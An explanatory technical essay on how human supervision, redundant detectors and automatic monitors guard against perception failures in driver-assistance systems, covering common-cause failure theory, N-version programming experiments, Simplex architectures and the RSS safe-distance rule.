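# Human Supervision and Redundant Checks as Safeguards in Driver-Assistance AI

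## Driver assistance and the idea of a second check

Driver assistance means vehicle functions that warn, brake, steer or accelerate while a human remains responsible for driving. They range from a chime that sounds when the gap to the car ahead closes too fast to systems that steer and control speed on a highway while the driver's hands rest. All of them depend on perception software, which uses camera images and radar echoes to work out where the lane runs and what is in it. In many cars this software is trained on data rather than built from hand-written rules alone. Learned perception is useful but sometimes wrong, so designers pair it with a second check, which may be an attentive driver, an independent automatic system, or both.

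Suppose a car has stopped in the middle lane of a highway at night, and another approaches from behind at 70 mph (about 31 metres per second) with its driver assistance on. Suppose also, using round figures for illustration, that the stopped car comes into view at 150 metres and that hard braking on a dry road slows the approaching car by 7 metres per second every second. The approaching car then needs about 70 metres to stop. It covers the other 80 metres in roughly two and a half seconds, and in that time the driver or the assistance system has to detect the stopped car, recognise it as an obstacle and apply the brakes.

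### What the functions do

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a US National Transportation Safety Board report on two night-time collisions with stationary vehicles, describes common driver-assistance functions in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E. Forward collision warning displays a message and sounds a chime when the sensors detect a hazard ahead, but leaves the response to the driver. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when the driver has not reacted enough, or adds force when the driver brakes too gently. Both act only briefly, in an emergency.

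Adaptive cruise control (ACC) continuously controls the car's speed while it is on. It holds the speed the driver has set, slows down to keep a set distance behind a slower vehicle, and speeds up again when the path clears. Lane centring continuously steers the car to keep it in the middle of its lane.

Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this deliberately because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment for a stopped vehicle, and a car that brakes suddenly for a bridge endangers the traffic behind it. Automatic emergency braking on the Mach-E has no such speed cut-off, but it activates only when radar and camera data together give high confidence that the object is a hazard. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of such systems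 to reach that confidence at high speed, in darkness and with a stationary target.

Ford has an interest in defending its product after fatal crashes, and the NTSB notes that a recent federal standard covers such scenes in its performance requirements. But the trade-off behind Ford's answer applies to every system of this type, because each needs a threshold for reacting to a possible hazard. A low threshold makes the car warn or brake when there is no real hazard, while a high one means it sometimes drives on towards a real one. Better sensors reduce both errors, but engineers still have to balance one against the other.

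### Who has to notice a failure

ACC and lane centring running together make up partial automation, or Level 2 in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers know as J3016. The taxonomy sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), according to the roles of the human and the machine. SAE uses "Driver Assistance" only for Level 1, where the machine either steers or controls speed but not both, though the phrase ordinarily covers more. Warnings and AEB fall outside the scale because they inform the driver or intervene briefly without changing the driver's role.

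At Level 2 that job is unusual because the machine does the visible work while the driver watches for hazards and for the machine's mistakes, and takes over when the automation falls short. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, says that a person using these features is driving even with both feet off the pedals and without steering. *Levels of Automation*, from the carmakers' association Alliance for Automotive Innovation, adds that the driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning". The last two words matter because the system may fail without giving any sign that something is wrong. In the night scene, the car simply does not begin to brake, which gives the driver very little to notice.

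At Level 3, the duty to notice problems moves from the human to the driving system. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021), a technically equivalent edition of J3016, describes a system that performs the whole driving task within the conditions it was designed for, and nobody has to supervise it. When it detects a failure or reaches the limit of those conditions, it issues a request to intervene and can keep driving for at least several seconds while the human takes over. In one example, which resembles the night scene, a traffic-jam feature meets a crash site it cannot handle, and the person in the driver's seat responds to its request by steering around the wreck. A Level 4 system must reach a stable stop without that person, for instance by switching on the hazard lights, parking on the shoulder and summoning help.

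At Level 2 the driver must notice when the system fails, while at Levels 3 and 4 the system must detect its own failures. This helps when a sensor stops working, which a computer can detect, but it helps less when the system misreads a scene. A Level 3 system that mistakes a stopped car for part of a bridge issues no takeover request, because nothing in its data marks the situation as unusual.

The levels also describe drivers' duties, not what they actually do. In SAE International's example, a driver who neglects the road while ACC is running still has the role of driver. Labelling a car Level 2 therefore assigns someone the second check but does not ensure that anyone performs it.

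### Broken parts, design faults and misjudged scenes

A driving system can fail because a part breaks, for example when a radar unit stops working or water gets into a connector. These failures come from wear and chance, and they affect one car at a time.

It can also go wrong through a design fault, such as a calculation that overflows when a value exceeds what the programmer allowed for. Every copy of the product leaves the factory with the fault, which stays hidden until certain conditions trigger it.

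Finally, the system may work as designed, with no broken parts or coding errors, and still misjudge the scene because its sensors and algorithms are not good enough to handle it.

Two international standards cover different sources of hazard. ISO 26262, whose vocabulary appears in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, whether caused by random hardware failures or systematic errors. ISO 21448, published as ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers insufficient specification or performance. *Driving safety forward*, from the British standards body BSI, describes the result as "hazardous behavior in the absence of faults". The distinction between the two categories is not perfectly sharp. ACC's rule of disregarding, at speed, vehicles it has never detected moving might seem a sensible compromise to an engineer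 but a design fault to a driver who discovers it at 70 mph.

The practical difference for the driver is whether the car can display a warning. In an example from ISO and SAE International, a steering feature loses one of its cameras, displays a malfunction message and disengages, and the driver takes over steering. The same text's definition of "system failure" excludes brief lapses of a Level 1 or Level 2 feature that result from inherent design limits. By that definition, a Level 2 car heading straight for the stopped vehicle has not failed, so it has no fault to detect and no message to display.

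Misjudgement is the main worry with learned perception. ISO 21448 excludes airbags and stability control because engineers already have trusted ways of testing them. The standard is meant for functions that need awareness of the surroundings, derived from complex sensors and algorithms. Stability control uses a handful of measured quantities, so engineers can write down the combinations on which it should act. They cannot write a similar rule for recognising a stationary car at night, from behind, with one tail light out and a truck's headlamps beyond it. Instead, they show the software many labelled images and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Those numbers determine how the software handles an unfamiliar image, but a reviewer cannot find mistakes by reading through them, as one could with a written rule.

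Vyas and Xu (2024) write in *Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles* that deep learning, the usual method, improves object identification but needs massive amounts of data and produces opaque models that are hard to verify. Their brief overview focuses mostly on Levels 3 and 4, but the same difficulty arises at any level of automation. A learned detector can miss a car even when its software has no bugs and its hardware works perfectly. Testing will reveal only some of the scenes in which it fails, because testers cannot think of them all.

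### Why a second copy is not enough

In engineering, redundancy means having more than one way to do or check the same task. In its simplest form, two computers run the same program, and if one fails, the other carries on. This works well against broken parts, since two sound computers seldom break at the same moment, but it doesn't protect against a design fault, because both computers share it.

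The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, is the standard illustration. The rocket measured its attitude and movement with two inertial reference systems that had identical hardware and software, one active and the other on standby. According to *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's account of the inquiry, the flight was normal for 36 seconds, then both systems failed simultaneously. The launcher veered off its path, broke up and exploded. The inquiry traced the loss of guidance to specification and design errors in the software both systems ran.

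Duplicating a learned detector does little to help with a scene that the detector cannot interpret. Two copies of one trained network return the same answer when given the same image. If each copy has its own camera, the images differ slightly, which may change the answer in a borderline case, but a scene that is hard for one copy will usually be hard for the other. This is a common-cause failure, in which one condition makes several supposedly separate checks fail together.

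The usual remedy is diversity, which means using redundant checks that differ in sensors, design, data or kind, so that they tend to fail on different occasions. Vyas and Xu give the example of combining camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), because each has its own strengths and drawbacks. A human driver differs more radically, since a driver who glimpses blinking hazard lights knows what they mean without having seen that particular car before. ISO cautions in its definition of diversity that diversity does not guarantee independence. Two very different checks may still both perform poorly on the same dark road, and working out how often both fail there requires probability theory.

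### Four arrangements

At Level 2, the driver supervises the machine. As the car closes on the stopped vehicle, adaptive cruise control and lane centring hold speed and lane, and the driver has to see the obstacle, realise that the car is not going to brake, and brake or steer instead. All of this has to happen within the two and a half seconds, including any time spent waiting to see whether the system will respond. The driver understands the scene better than the system does, but may not be paying attention when it matters.

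The machine can back up the driver, as AEB does by braking when a collision is close and the driver has done too little. Its monitoring does not lapse through boredom, and it needs only a simple model of traffic. However, it must determine shortly before impact, with high confidence, that the object ahead is a vehicle and not a bridge. If it fails to identify a vehicle, the driver is no worse off than in a car without AEB, unless they were relying on it.

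A monitor is an automatic system that observes a driving system and warns, blocks or takes over when it finds danger. On the dark highway, the main system has classed the lane as clear, so a monitor that repeats the same calculation is useless. The monitor needs other evidence, perhaps from a different sensor or a detector trained on different data. It also needs a rule for what to do when it disagrees with the main system. If it brakes at every disagreement, the car will brake for bridges again, but if it only sounds an alarm, the driver must take over with less time left to react.

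A machine can also check whether the driver is paying attention. A driver monitoring system usually estimates this from gaze, head position or contact with the steering wheel. It does not look for the stopped car, and all it can do in time is get the driver to look back at the road. The driver still has to see the car and act. The NTSB reports that the Mach-E gives its first alert after the driver has looked away continuously for more than five seconds. That is about twice the time available in the scene, so this kind of check can only help by keeping drivers watchful beforehand.

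Real cars combine these arrangements. In a Mach-E under hands-free Level 2 control, the driver supervises the machine, a camera on the steering column monitors the driver, and AEB serves as a backup unless the driver has disabled it. Together they provide less protection than three independent safeguards would, because AEB and the driving functions use the same forward-facing camera and the same few radars, and the driver-monitoring camera helps only if the driver can and does respond.

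A driver and an assistance system, like any other pair of checks, should be compared with the better of the two working alone, because comparing them with the weaker one sets too low a bar. Suppose a careful driver without assistance would nearly always see a stopped car and brake. A Level 2 car with a half-attentive driver may do much better than the machine alone and still do worse than that careful driver would have done unaided. For the pair to be safer than its better member, the second check has to catch dangers that the first misses, catch them early enough, and avoid causing new ones through false alarms. Each member must also perform about as well in the pair as it did alone. A spare computer easily meets this last condition, but a driver may not, because people who rely on a dependable machine tend to check it less, a tendency known as automation complacency.

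## When two checks fail together

### What independence would buy

Two checks fail independently if knowing that one has missed a hazard does not change the chance that the other misses it too. The chance that both miss it is then the product of their separate chances of missing it.

Suppose a car has two detectors, either of which can trigger the brakes, and each misses 1 hazard in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same hazard 1 time in 1,000,000. Adding the second detector therefore cuts misses a thousandfold without improving either device.

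Now suppose that the misses cluster. In 99% of the scenes that contain a hazard, neither detector misses it. The other 1% are hard, perhaps because the road is dark or something half hides the car ahead, and each detector misses the hazard in 10% of those. Each still misses 1% × 10% of all hazards, or 1 in 1,000, so a test that counts one detector's misses gives the same result as before. But both detectors now miss the same hazard in 1% × 10% × 10% of scenes, or 1 in 10,000, 100 times as often as independence predicts.

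Engineers define a check's coverage as the share of a system's dangerous failures that the check catches in time. The second detector's coverage is 99.9% if the two detectors are independent, but 90% if the same scenes are hard for both. It is lower in the second case because a miss by the first detector shows that the scene is hard, and in hard scenes the second detector misses one time in ten. The detectors have no other connection in this example. They share no wiring, and within hard scenes they miss at random.

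### Why uneven difficulty matters

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) put this reasoning into a general formula in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They studied N-version programming, in which several teams write separate programs from one specification and the system takes a majority vote on the output. They defined θ(x) as the share of all the programs such teams might write that would fail on input x. For a driving system, x is a scene and θ(x) is the chance that a detector built in a given way misses the hazard in it.

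Two separately built detectors both miss the hazard in scene x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all scenes, in the proportions in which cars meet them, gives

P(both miss) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared mean is the joint miss rate we would expect if the two checks failed independently, and the variance measures how unevenly difficulty is spread across scenes. In the example above, the squared mean is 0.000001 and the variance is 0.000099. They add up to 1 in 10,000, so uneven difficulty accounts for 99% of the joint misses.

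A variance cannot be negative, so detectors of the same kind can at best fail together as rarely, on average, as independent ones would, and only if every scene is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty unlikely in most applications. They also warned against assuming that failures are independent because they are rare. If engineers in the example reduce hard scenes from 1% to 0.1% of all scenes, each detector misses 1 hazard in 10,000 and both miss 1 in 100,000. Independence would predict 1 in 100 million. The pair now misses a tenth as many hazards as before, but the prediction is too low by a factor of 1,000 instead of 100.

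Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real programs, so they used made-up distributions of difficulty. In one, a single program failed on about 2 inputs in 10,000, and the goal was a voting system that failed on fewer than one in a billion. Five programs would have been enough if they failed independently, but the model required seventeen. Adding programs can even do harm, because on an input that more than half of the population of programs gets wrong, the wrong answers tend to outvote the right ones, and they do so more reliably as the number of voters grows.

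The formula explains why multiplying failure rates is unsafe, but it does not give a better figure for a particular car. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that measuring θ(x) would require running many separately developed versions on the same input, and a real project has two or three. The formula also gives an average over possible pairs, so any actual pair may do better or worse.

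### Checks with opposite weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions come from the same kind of development. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the methods differ, which gives each check its own difficulty function. For checks A and B,

P(both miss) = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if scenes that are hard for A tend to be hard for B. It is negative if A's hard scenes tend to be easy for B, and the two checks then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

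Suppose that 1% of hazards appear in the dark, where a camera misses 10% of them, and another 1% stand beside metal barriers, where a radar misses 10%. Each sensor misses only 1 in 100,000 of all other hazards, including those that are hard for the other sensor. Each sensor's overall miss rate is then about 1 in 1,000. Both miss the same hazard about 1 time in 50 million, compared with 1 in 1 million if their misses were independent.

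Even a small number of hazards that are hard for both sensors can greatly reduce that advantage. Suppose a further 0.1% of hazards are of this kind, such as a stopped car hidden behind a truck until the truck swerves out of the lane, and each sensor misses 10% of them. They would add joint misses at a rate of 1 in 100,000, five hundred times the rate from all other scenes. Engineers should therefore look for more scenes like these before working on the camera's night vision.

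Littlewood and Miller showed that using different methods makes two checks less likely to fail together, but it does not guarantee a negative covariance. The formula also treats each check's difficulty as fixed, which suits a radar better than a driver, whose attention changes as they gain experience with the machine.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system that decided from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had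 to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Each program got a different set of tests so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that, if failures were independent, two or more programs would fail together on about 127 inputs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. Their test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

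Several people might easily make some of these mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not in a computer's limited precision. When three points lie on a straight line, the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. The common failures the researchers had analysed involved programs from both universities, so contact between classmates does not explain them.

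Majority voting still helped, cutting the average failure rate from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004 for a group of three, roughly a seventeenfold improvement. Littlewood and colleagues caution that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. A designer who could identify the best program in advance might do better using it alone, but identifying it is hard.

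### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped found N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected Knight and Leveson's result. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) describes the method as a disciplined process with diversity requirements, communication protocols and rules that isolate the teams from each other. The critics argued that Knight and Leveson had measured the quality of casual classroom programming, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. They pointed to a UCLA study of six programs in six languages, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

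In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson replied that independence concerns failures on the same input, so counting identical faults does not measure it. Many of the coincident failures in their own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. They found no sign that the UCLA study had tested for independence. Its 64-page specification prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the teams less room to differ. Knight and Leveson also cited a NASA experiment in which teams from four universities wrote 20 programs using a method close to that of the UCLA study. The team that analysed the data, which included one of the critics, found that those failures were not independent either.

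Both sides were defending their own work, but the NASA result is strong evidence against the critics. Their argument has some theoretical support, because difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's model depends on how teams develop their programs, and a better process might spread that difficulty more evenly. That effect would have to be measured, and the critics offered no count of coincident failures.

Knight and Leveson claimed less than the dispute suggests. They rejected the assumption that versions fail independently for one problem, said that the result might not extend to others, and did not conclude that N-version programming was useless. Their programs were only a few hundred lines long, and they conceded in their reply that relying on students was a real weakness of all these university experiments. Fifteen years later, Littlewood and colleagues reviewed the controlled studies they knew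 of and found that, in every one, combined versions were on average more reliable than single ones. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) put the typical gain from diverse software at ten to a hundred times fewer failures.

### What learned systems have in common

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 language models, and asked each combination for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the screening. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Shared failures also occurred between programs written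 in different languages and between programs from different coding tools. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and they list overlapping training data among the factors that could have made the programs alike.

Voting among three programs cut the mean number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, but the gain was uneven. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, roughly two-thirds (11,844) never failed on this test. The remaining groups must therefore have averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than the average single program.

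The mechanism behind these coding results also applies to cars, although the ratios do not, because perception is a different task. Two learned detectors from different companies may still have learned from similar pictures, with labels that follow the same conventions. If neither set of pictures contains an overturned truck, both detectors may fail to recognise one.

While testing a self-driving golf cart indoors, Bloomfield and colleagues placed a panel in front of it printed with the back of a car, surrounded by blank white space. The cart's object-recognition network often labelled the panel "bed". They suspected that the network had learned from images with a different context and suggested printing the car on a road instead. A second network trained on the same images could easily make the same mistake, even with a different internal structure, because it would have learned the same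 associations between objects and backgrounds.

Two networks that use the same camera can both fail because of glare, dirt or a blind spot. Giving each network its own sensor removes some of these common causes, but not necessarily all. The golf cart had a lidar, which works on a different physical principle from a camera and was supposed to detect obstacles in the camera's blind spot. In one test, the lidar either missed such an obstacle or measured its distance poorly, so both sensors were weak in the same place.

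Designers can seek diversity at several levels. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend different training sets, network structures, development tools and sensor manufacturers. Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019), in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe deeper differences. One processing chain might identify objects and then plan a path around them, while another uses a single network to turn the image directly into a steering command. A car might also confirm a traffic light's colour through a radio signal from the roadside. The radio signal is probably the most independent of these checks because low sun on the lens doesn't affect it, whereas networks that differ only in structure still share the same pixels and labels.

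Diversity can also shrink after the design is finished. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions more alike. If two teams test against the same library of recorded scenes, they will both fix the faults those scenes expose, leaving both systems with the faults that appear only in other scenes.

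Retraining a network can introduce new errors even when it improves overall accuracy. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that sorted computer-network sessions into harmless ones and attacks, and its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%. But of the 170,603 test sessions, it now got 784 wrong that it had previously got right. In a car, an update might improve the camera network overall but stop it recognising objects that the lidar tends to miss. The camera and lidar together would then perform worse. Bloomfield and colleagues did not test this on a vehicle, but they found nothing to rule it out.

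### Why road testing seldom settles the matter

Measuring directly how often both checks fail together takes many trials. According to Littlewood and colleagues, a system must complete about 4,600 trials without a failure for us to be 99% confident that it fails no more than 1 time in 1,000. Lowering that limit by a factor of 1,000 requires 1,000 times as many trials, so showing with the same confidence that two checks jointly miss no more than 1 hazard in 1,000,000 takes about 4.6 million hazards without a joint miss.

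Each trial is a hazard that the checks must respond to, and most driving involves no such hazard. If a car met one every 1,000 miles, say, the test would cover 4.6 billion miles. Bloomfield and colleagues quote an estimate by the research organisation RAND that fully autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries. Existing test fleets would take decades or centuries to drive that far.

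An engineer could instead collect the hazards that the first detector missed and test the second detector on them. If the second detector catches 44 of these in a row, the engineer can be 99% confident that it misses fewer than one in ten of them. If the first detector misses 1 hazard in 1,000, collecting 44 misses takes about 44,000 hazards, which a large fleet could encounter. Full independence requires the second detector to miss only 1 in 1,000 of the hazards that the first missed. Showing this takes about 4,600 misses by the first detector, which again means 4.6 million hazards. Testing can therefore reveal strong dependence far more easily than it can confirm independence.

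Software updates make matters worse. Littlewood and colleagues describe the conservative policy as treating a corrected program as a new one and restarting the count of failure-free trials, because a repair can introduce new faults. The retraining result suggests the same caution for learned detectors. Under that policy, a carmaker that sends out several updates a year would have to restart the count each time and would never finish it.

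Simulation can generate millions of hazards, but it exposes only the weaknesses that its designers have managed to reproduce. Laboratory tests revealed the golf cart's failure to recognise vehicles and the lidar's trouble in the blind spot, neither of which had appeared in the fully virtual tests.

### What a useful second check needs

Since nobody can directly measure how often a very reliable pair of checks fails together, much of the case for a second check has to rest on its design. The two checks need to fail for different reasons, and engineers have to establish this by working out what would defeat each one and looking for overlaps. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers do not rely on luck to make separate designs differ, but search for common causes of failure and change the designs to remove them.

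The second check must also detect the hazard in time. The formulas above treat every scene as either caught or missed, and a detection that comes too late for braking should count as a miss. According to its lidar log, the golf cart should have stopped much earlier than it did, and the team had not yet found out why it stopped late.

A check that detects a danger must also be able to trigger a response. When two checks disagree, a majority vote cannot decide between them. The designers of the golf cart's distance measurement gave the lidar priority and used the stereo camera to check it. Cheng and colleagues describe two simpler rules. Under an OR rule, the car reacts if either detector reports an obstacle, and under an AND rule, it reacts only if both do.

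The choice between these rules depends largely on how many false alarms drivers and following traffic can tolerate. Suppose each detector brakes needlessly once in 10,000 miles, at different moments. An OR rule gives nearly two needless stops in that distance. An AND rule removes almost all of them, but it fails if either detector misses a hazard. Under this rule, the detectors from the first example, which find the same scenes hard, would together miss 19 hazards in 10,000, compared with 10 for one detector alone. The earlier calculation of a second check's benefit holds only if either detector can stop the car on its own.

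Finally, connecting the parts must not create new faults. The golf cart's distance readings fluctuated from one camera frame to the next, so a stationary object at a safe distance sometimes appeared too close. Each such reading produced a brake command, after which the cart could not speed up again until it had stopped completely. Bloomfield and colleagues proposed that the cart should react only after several brake commands in a row. That would prevent most of the needless stops but briefly delay every necessary one.

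## Automatic monitors for a learned driving system

### A simple checker for a complex driver

Engineers cannot verify a learned driving system by reading its rules, but they can run a smaller program beside it that blocks dangerous actions and is simple enough to verify. The learned system is called the doer and the smaller program the checker. The doer may need millions of learned parameters to drive well, but the checker only has to recognise when an action would be dangerous, which sometimes takes just a few lines of arithmetic.

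Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, propose a main channel that does all the ordinary driving and a simpler supervisor that takes over when the main channel has a critical error. They prefer this to duplicating the main system because a duplicate shares the original's weaknesses and is just as hard to verify. If designers instead build two different versions of the main system, they need a rule for what happens when the two disagree.

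The supervisor only has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the side of the road, not complete the journey. It does this with a few predictable manoeuvres. Stopping in the lane is the easiest to program, but it can be dangerous in a tunnel or in the fast lane of a highway, so even a simple supervisor needs some ability to perceive the road and steer.

Pairing the doer with a checker also reduces development work. ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, grades each function by the risk its failure would pose and requires stricter development for higher grades. If a checker enforces the limits, engineers can develop the doer to a lower grade, because the checker is now responsible for detecting violations. Safety then depends on how well the checker works. Törngren and colleagues observe that when nothing detects a critical error, the car enters a hazardous state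 with unknown consequences. It may crash, or the error may pass unnoticed.

This design is for Level 3 and above. At Level 2, a monitor can also alert the driver to intervene, which makes it cheaper to build but dependent on the driver having enough time to respond.

### Switching to a controller that engineers trust

Lui Sha and colleagues developed an early version of this idea, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It has two controllers, a high-performance one that drives well but that nobody can fully verify, and a high-assurance one that is simpler and well understood. A monitor checks whether the machine is within an envelope, the set of states from which the high-assurance controller can recover. Before the machine leaves the envelope, the monitor switches to the high-assurance controller.

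*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety in Deep-Learning-Powered Autonomous Systems* (2025) applies the scheme to a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The pendulum's state, x, is a list of numbers such as its angle from upright and its speed. The monitor calculates an instability index, xᵀPx, where P is a fixed table of weights. The index is zero when the pendulum is upright and still, and it grows as the pendulum tips or speeds up.

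The designers defined two regions around the pendulum's balance point. The safe controller can always bring the pendulum back from anywhere in the larger region. The learned controller may take over only inside the smaller one, which leaves a margin so that it does not restart on the edge of an unrecoverable state. In one test, after a strong push, the learned controller was driving the pendulum towards instability. The monitor detected this and switched to the safe controller, which brought the pendulum back near upright before the learned controller resumed.

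For a car approaching a stationary vehicle, the envelope consists of the distances at which hard braking still prevents a collision. In the night scene from the first section, the shortest such distance is about 70 metres. If the monitor switches to hard braking with only 60 metres left, the car hits the stationary vehicle at 11 metres per second, or about 25 mph. The crash is far less violent than one at full speed, but the intervention is not successful by Simplex's standard.

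Törngren and colleagues point out that Simplex assumes a closed world, meaning that designers can determine the envelope in advance. Physics determines the pendulum's envelope, but a car's also depends on other drivers, who may cut in or brake without warning, and on how much grip the tyres have at the time.

The trusted controller also tends to give an uncomfortable ride. *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework Combining Machine Learning and Rule-based* (2022) runs a learned controller and a safety controller in parallel, and notes that the safety controller may sacrifice efficiency and comfort. It therefore trains the learned controller to choose actions that do not trigger the safety controller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) also limits interference. Its shield monitors a system that learns by trial and error, and replaces a chosen action only if that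 action would break a stated safety rule. Both designs can work without anyone knowing how the learned part makes its decisions, provided that someone can state the safety rule.

### A rule for the distance ahead

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known attempt to state such a rule for traffic. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS has rules for situations such as side-by-side driving and right of way, but its rule for following another vehicle is the easiest to check by hand.

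The rule assumes a worst case. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond and may be accelerating during that time. Then it brakes, at no less than some guaranteed rate, until it stops. The safe distance is the smallest gap at which the two cars still do not touch:

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time, b_min is the rear car's guaranteed minimum braking, and b_max is the front car's hardest possible braking. The terms containing ρ² and v_r × ρ give the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The fraction with b_min in its denominator is the rear car's braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the fraction with b_max in its denominator is the front car's stopping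 distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 31 metres per second, the response time is half a second, and a, b_min and b_max are 2, 7 and 9 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 15.8 metres before braking and 73.1 metres while braking, and the front car covers 53.4 metres. The safe distance is 15.8 + 73.1 − 53.4, or 35.5 metres, a gap of a little over one second.

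If the vehicle in front is stationary, the subtracted term is zero and the safe distance rises to about 89 metres. In the night scene the stopped car comes into view at 150 metres, so a monitor applying RSS would have about two seconds to detect it before the gap became unsafe.

The required following distance depends heavily on the chosen constants. If the designers let the rear car brake at only 4 metres per second squared, perhaps for passenger comfort, the distance rises from 35.5 to about 90 metres. Other drivers would keep moving into a gap that long, and the car would have to fall back each time. A braking rate of 7 keeps the gap practical, but a wet road may not provide enough grip for it. A car that can brake at only 4 needs about 144 metres to respond and stop behind a stationary vehicle, but a gap of 89 metres would still satisfy the rule.

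RSS proves that a car that keeps the distance and responds as prescribed will not run into the vehicle ahead, provided the constants hold and the measurements are right. The car may still be hit from behind. RSS's makers meant the rules to settle which driver is responsible for a collision, and they treated perception errors as a separate problem.

### What a monitor can look at

RSS checks planned motion, which is the driving software's last output before the car moves. Designers can also place a monitor at an earlier stage of that software.

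Before the driving network uses a camera image, an input monitor checks it for dirt on the lens, glare, fog, or scenes unlike the training images. This can give early warning, but the monitor can also flag unusual images that the network would handle correctly and miss ordinary-looking images that contain an object the network cannot recognise.

A monitor of the model's internal state reads the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. It might compare them with patterns recorded during training and raise an alert when they look unfamiliar, but this check misses errors that produce familiar numbers. It might also use the network's stated confidence, though *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) lists over-confidence among the known problems of neural networks.

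A perception monitor checks the list of objects that the network reports for signs of error, such as a van that vanishes from one frame to the next or a pedestrian four metres tall. It can also compare the list with data from another sensor or with the output of a second learned network, which the next section covers. Without such outside evidence, the monitor can find contradictions in the list but will have trouble detecting an object that the network never reported.

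This limitation matters most for monitors of planned motion. Suppose engineers install an RSS monitor that makes no calculation errors and feed it the main system's list of objects. In the night scene, the main system has missed the stopped car, so the list contains no vehicle ahead. The monitor therefore has no gap to measure or limit to enforce, and it approves a plan to continue at 31 metres per second.

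A monitor that relies on the driving system's own perception cannot catch failures caused by objects that perception missed, however carefully it is programmed. If a system has 1,000 dangerous failures, 600 from missed objects and 400 from bad plans around detected objects, the monitor can catch at most the 400. It is still worth having because planners do make mistakes. But a carmaker that verifies only the monitor's arithmetic has verified safety only for the road as the system perceives it, which may leave out real objects.

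To catch the other 600, a monitor needs separate evidence about the road. In the design by Törngren and colleagues, the supervisor makes and analyses its own observations, but the two channels share the steering, brakes and other basic machinery. The separate sensing can be crude. If a radar detects something large and stationary 100 metres ahead in the lane, the monitor has a reason to brake without knowing what the object is. But the object may be a bridge, which is the problem behind Ford's rule for stationary objects.

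### Scoring a monitor

To compare monitors, an engineer needs to count what each one adds and what it costs. Guerin and colleagues propose three measures for this. They give every outcome a safety score, which drops when the car gets into danger, and a mission score, which drops when it fails to make progress. Averaging over the scenes that the car is meant to handle, in the proportions in which it meets them, they define:

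Safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it

Residual hazard = safety with perfect perception − safety with the monitor

Availability cost = mission score without the monitor − mission score with it

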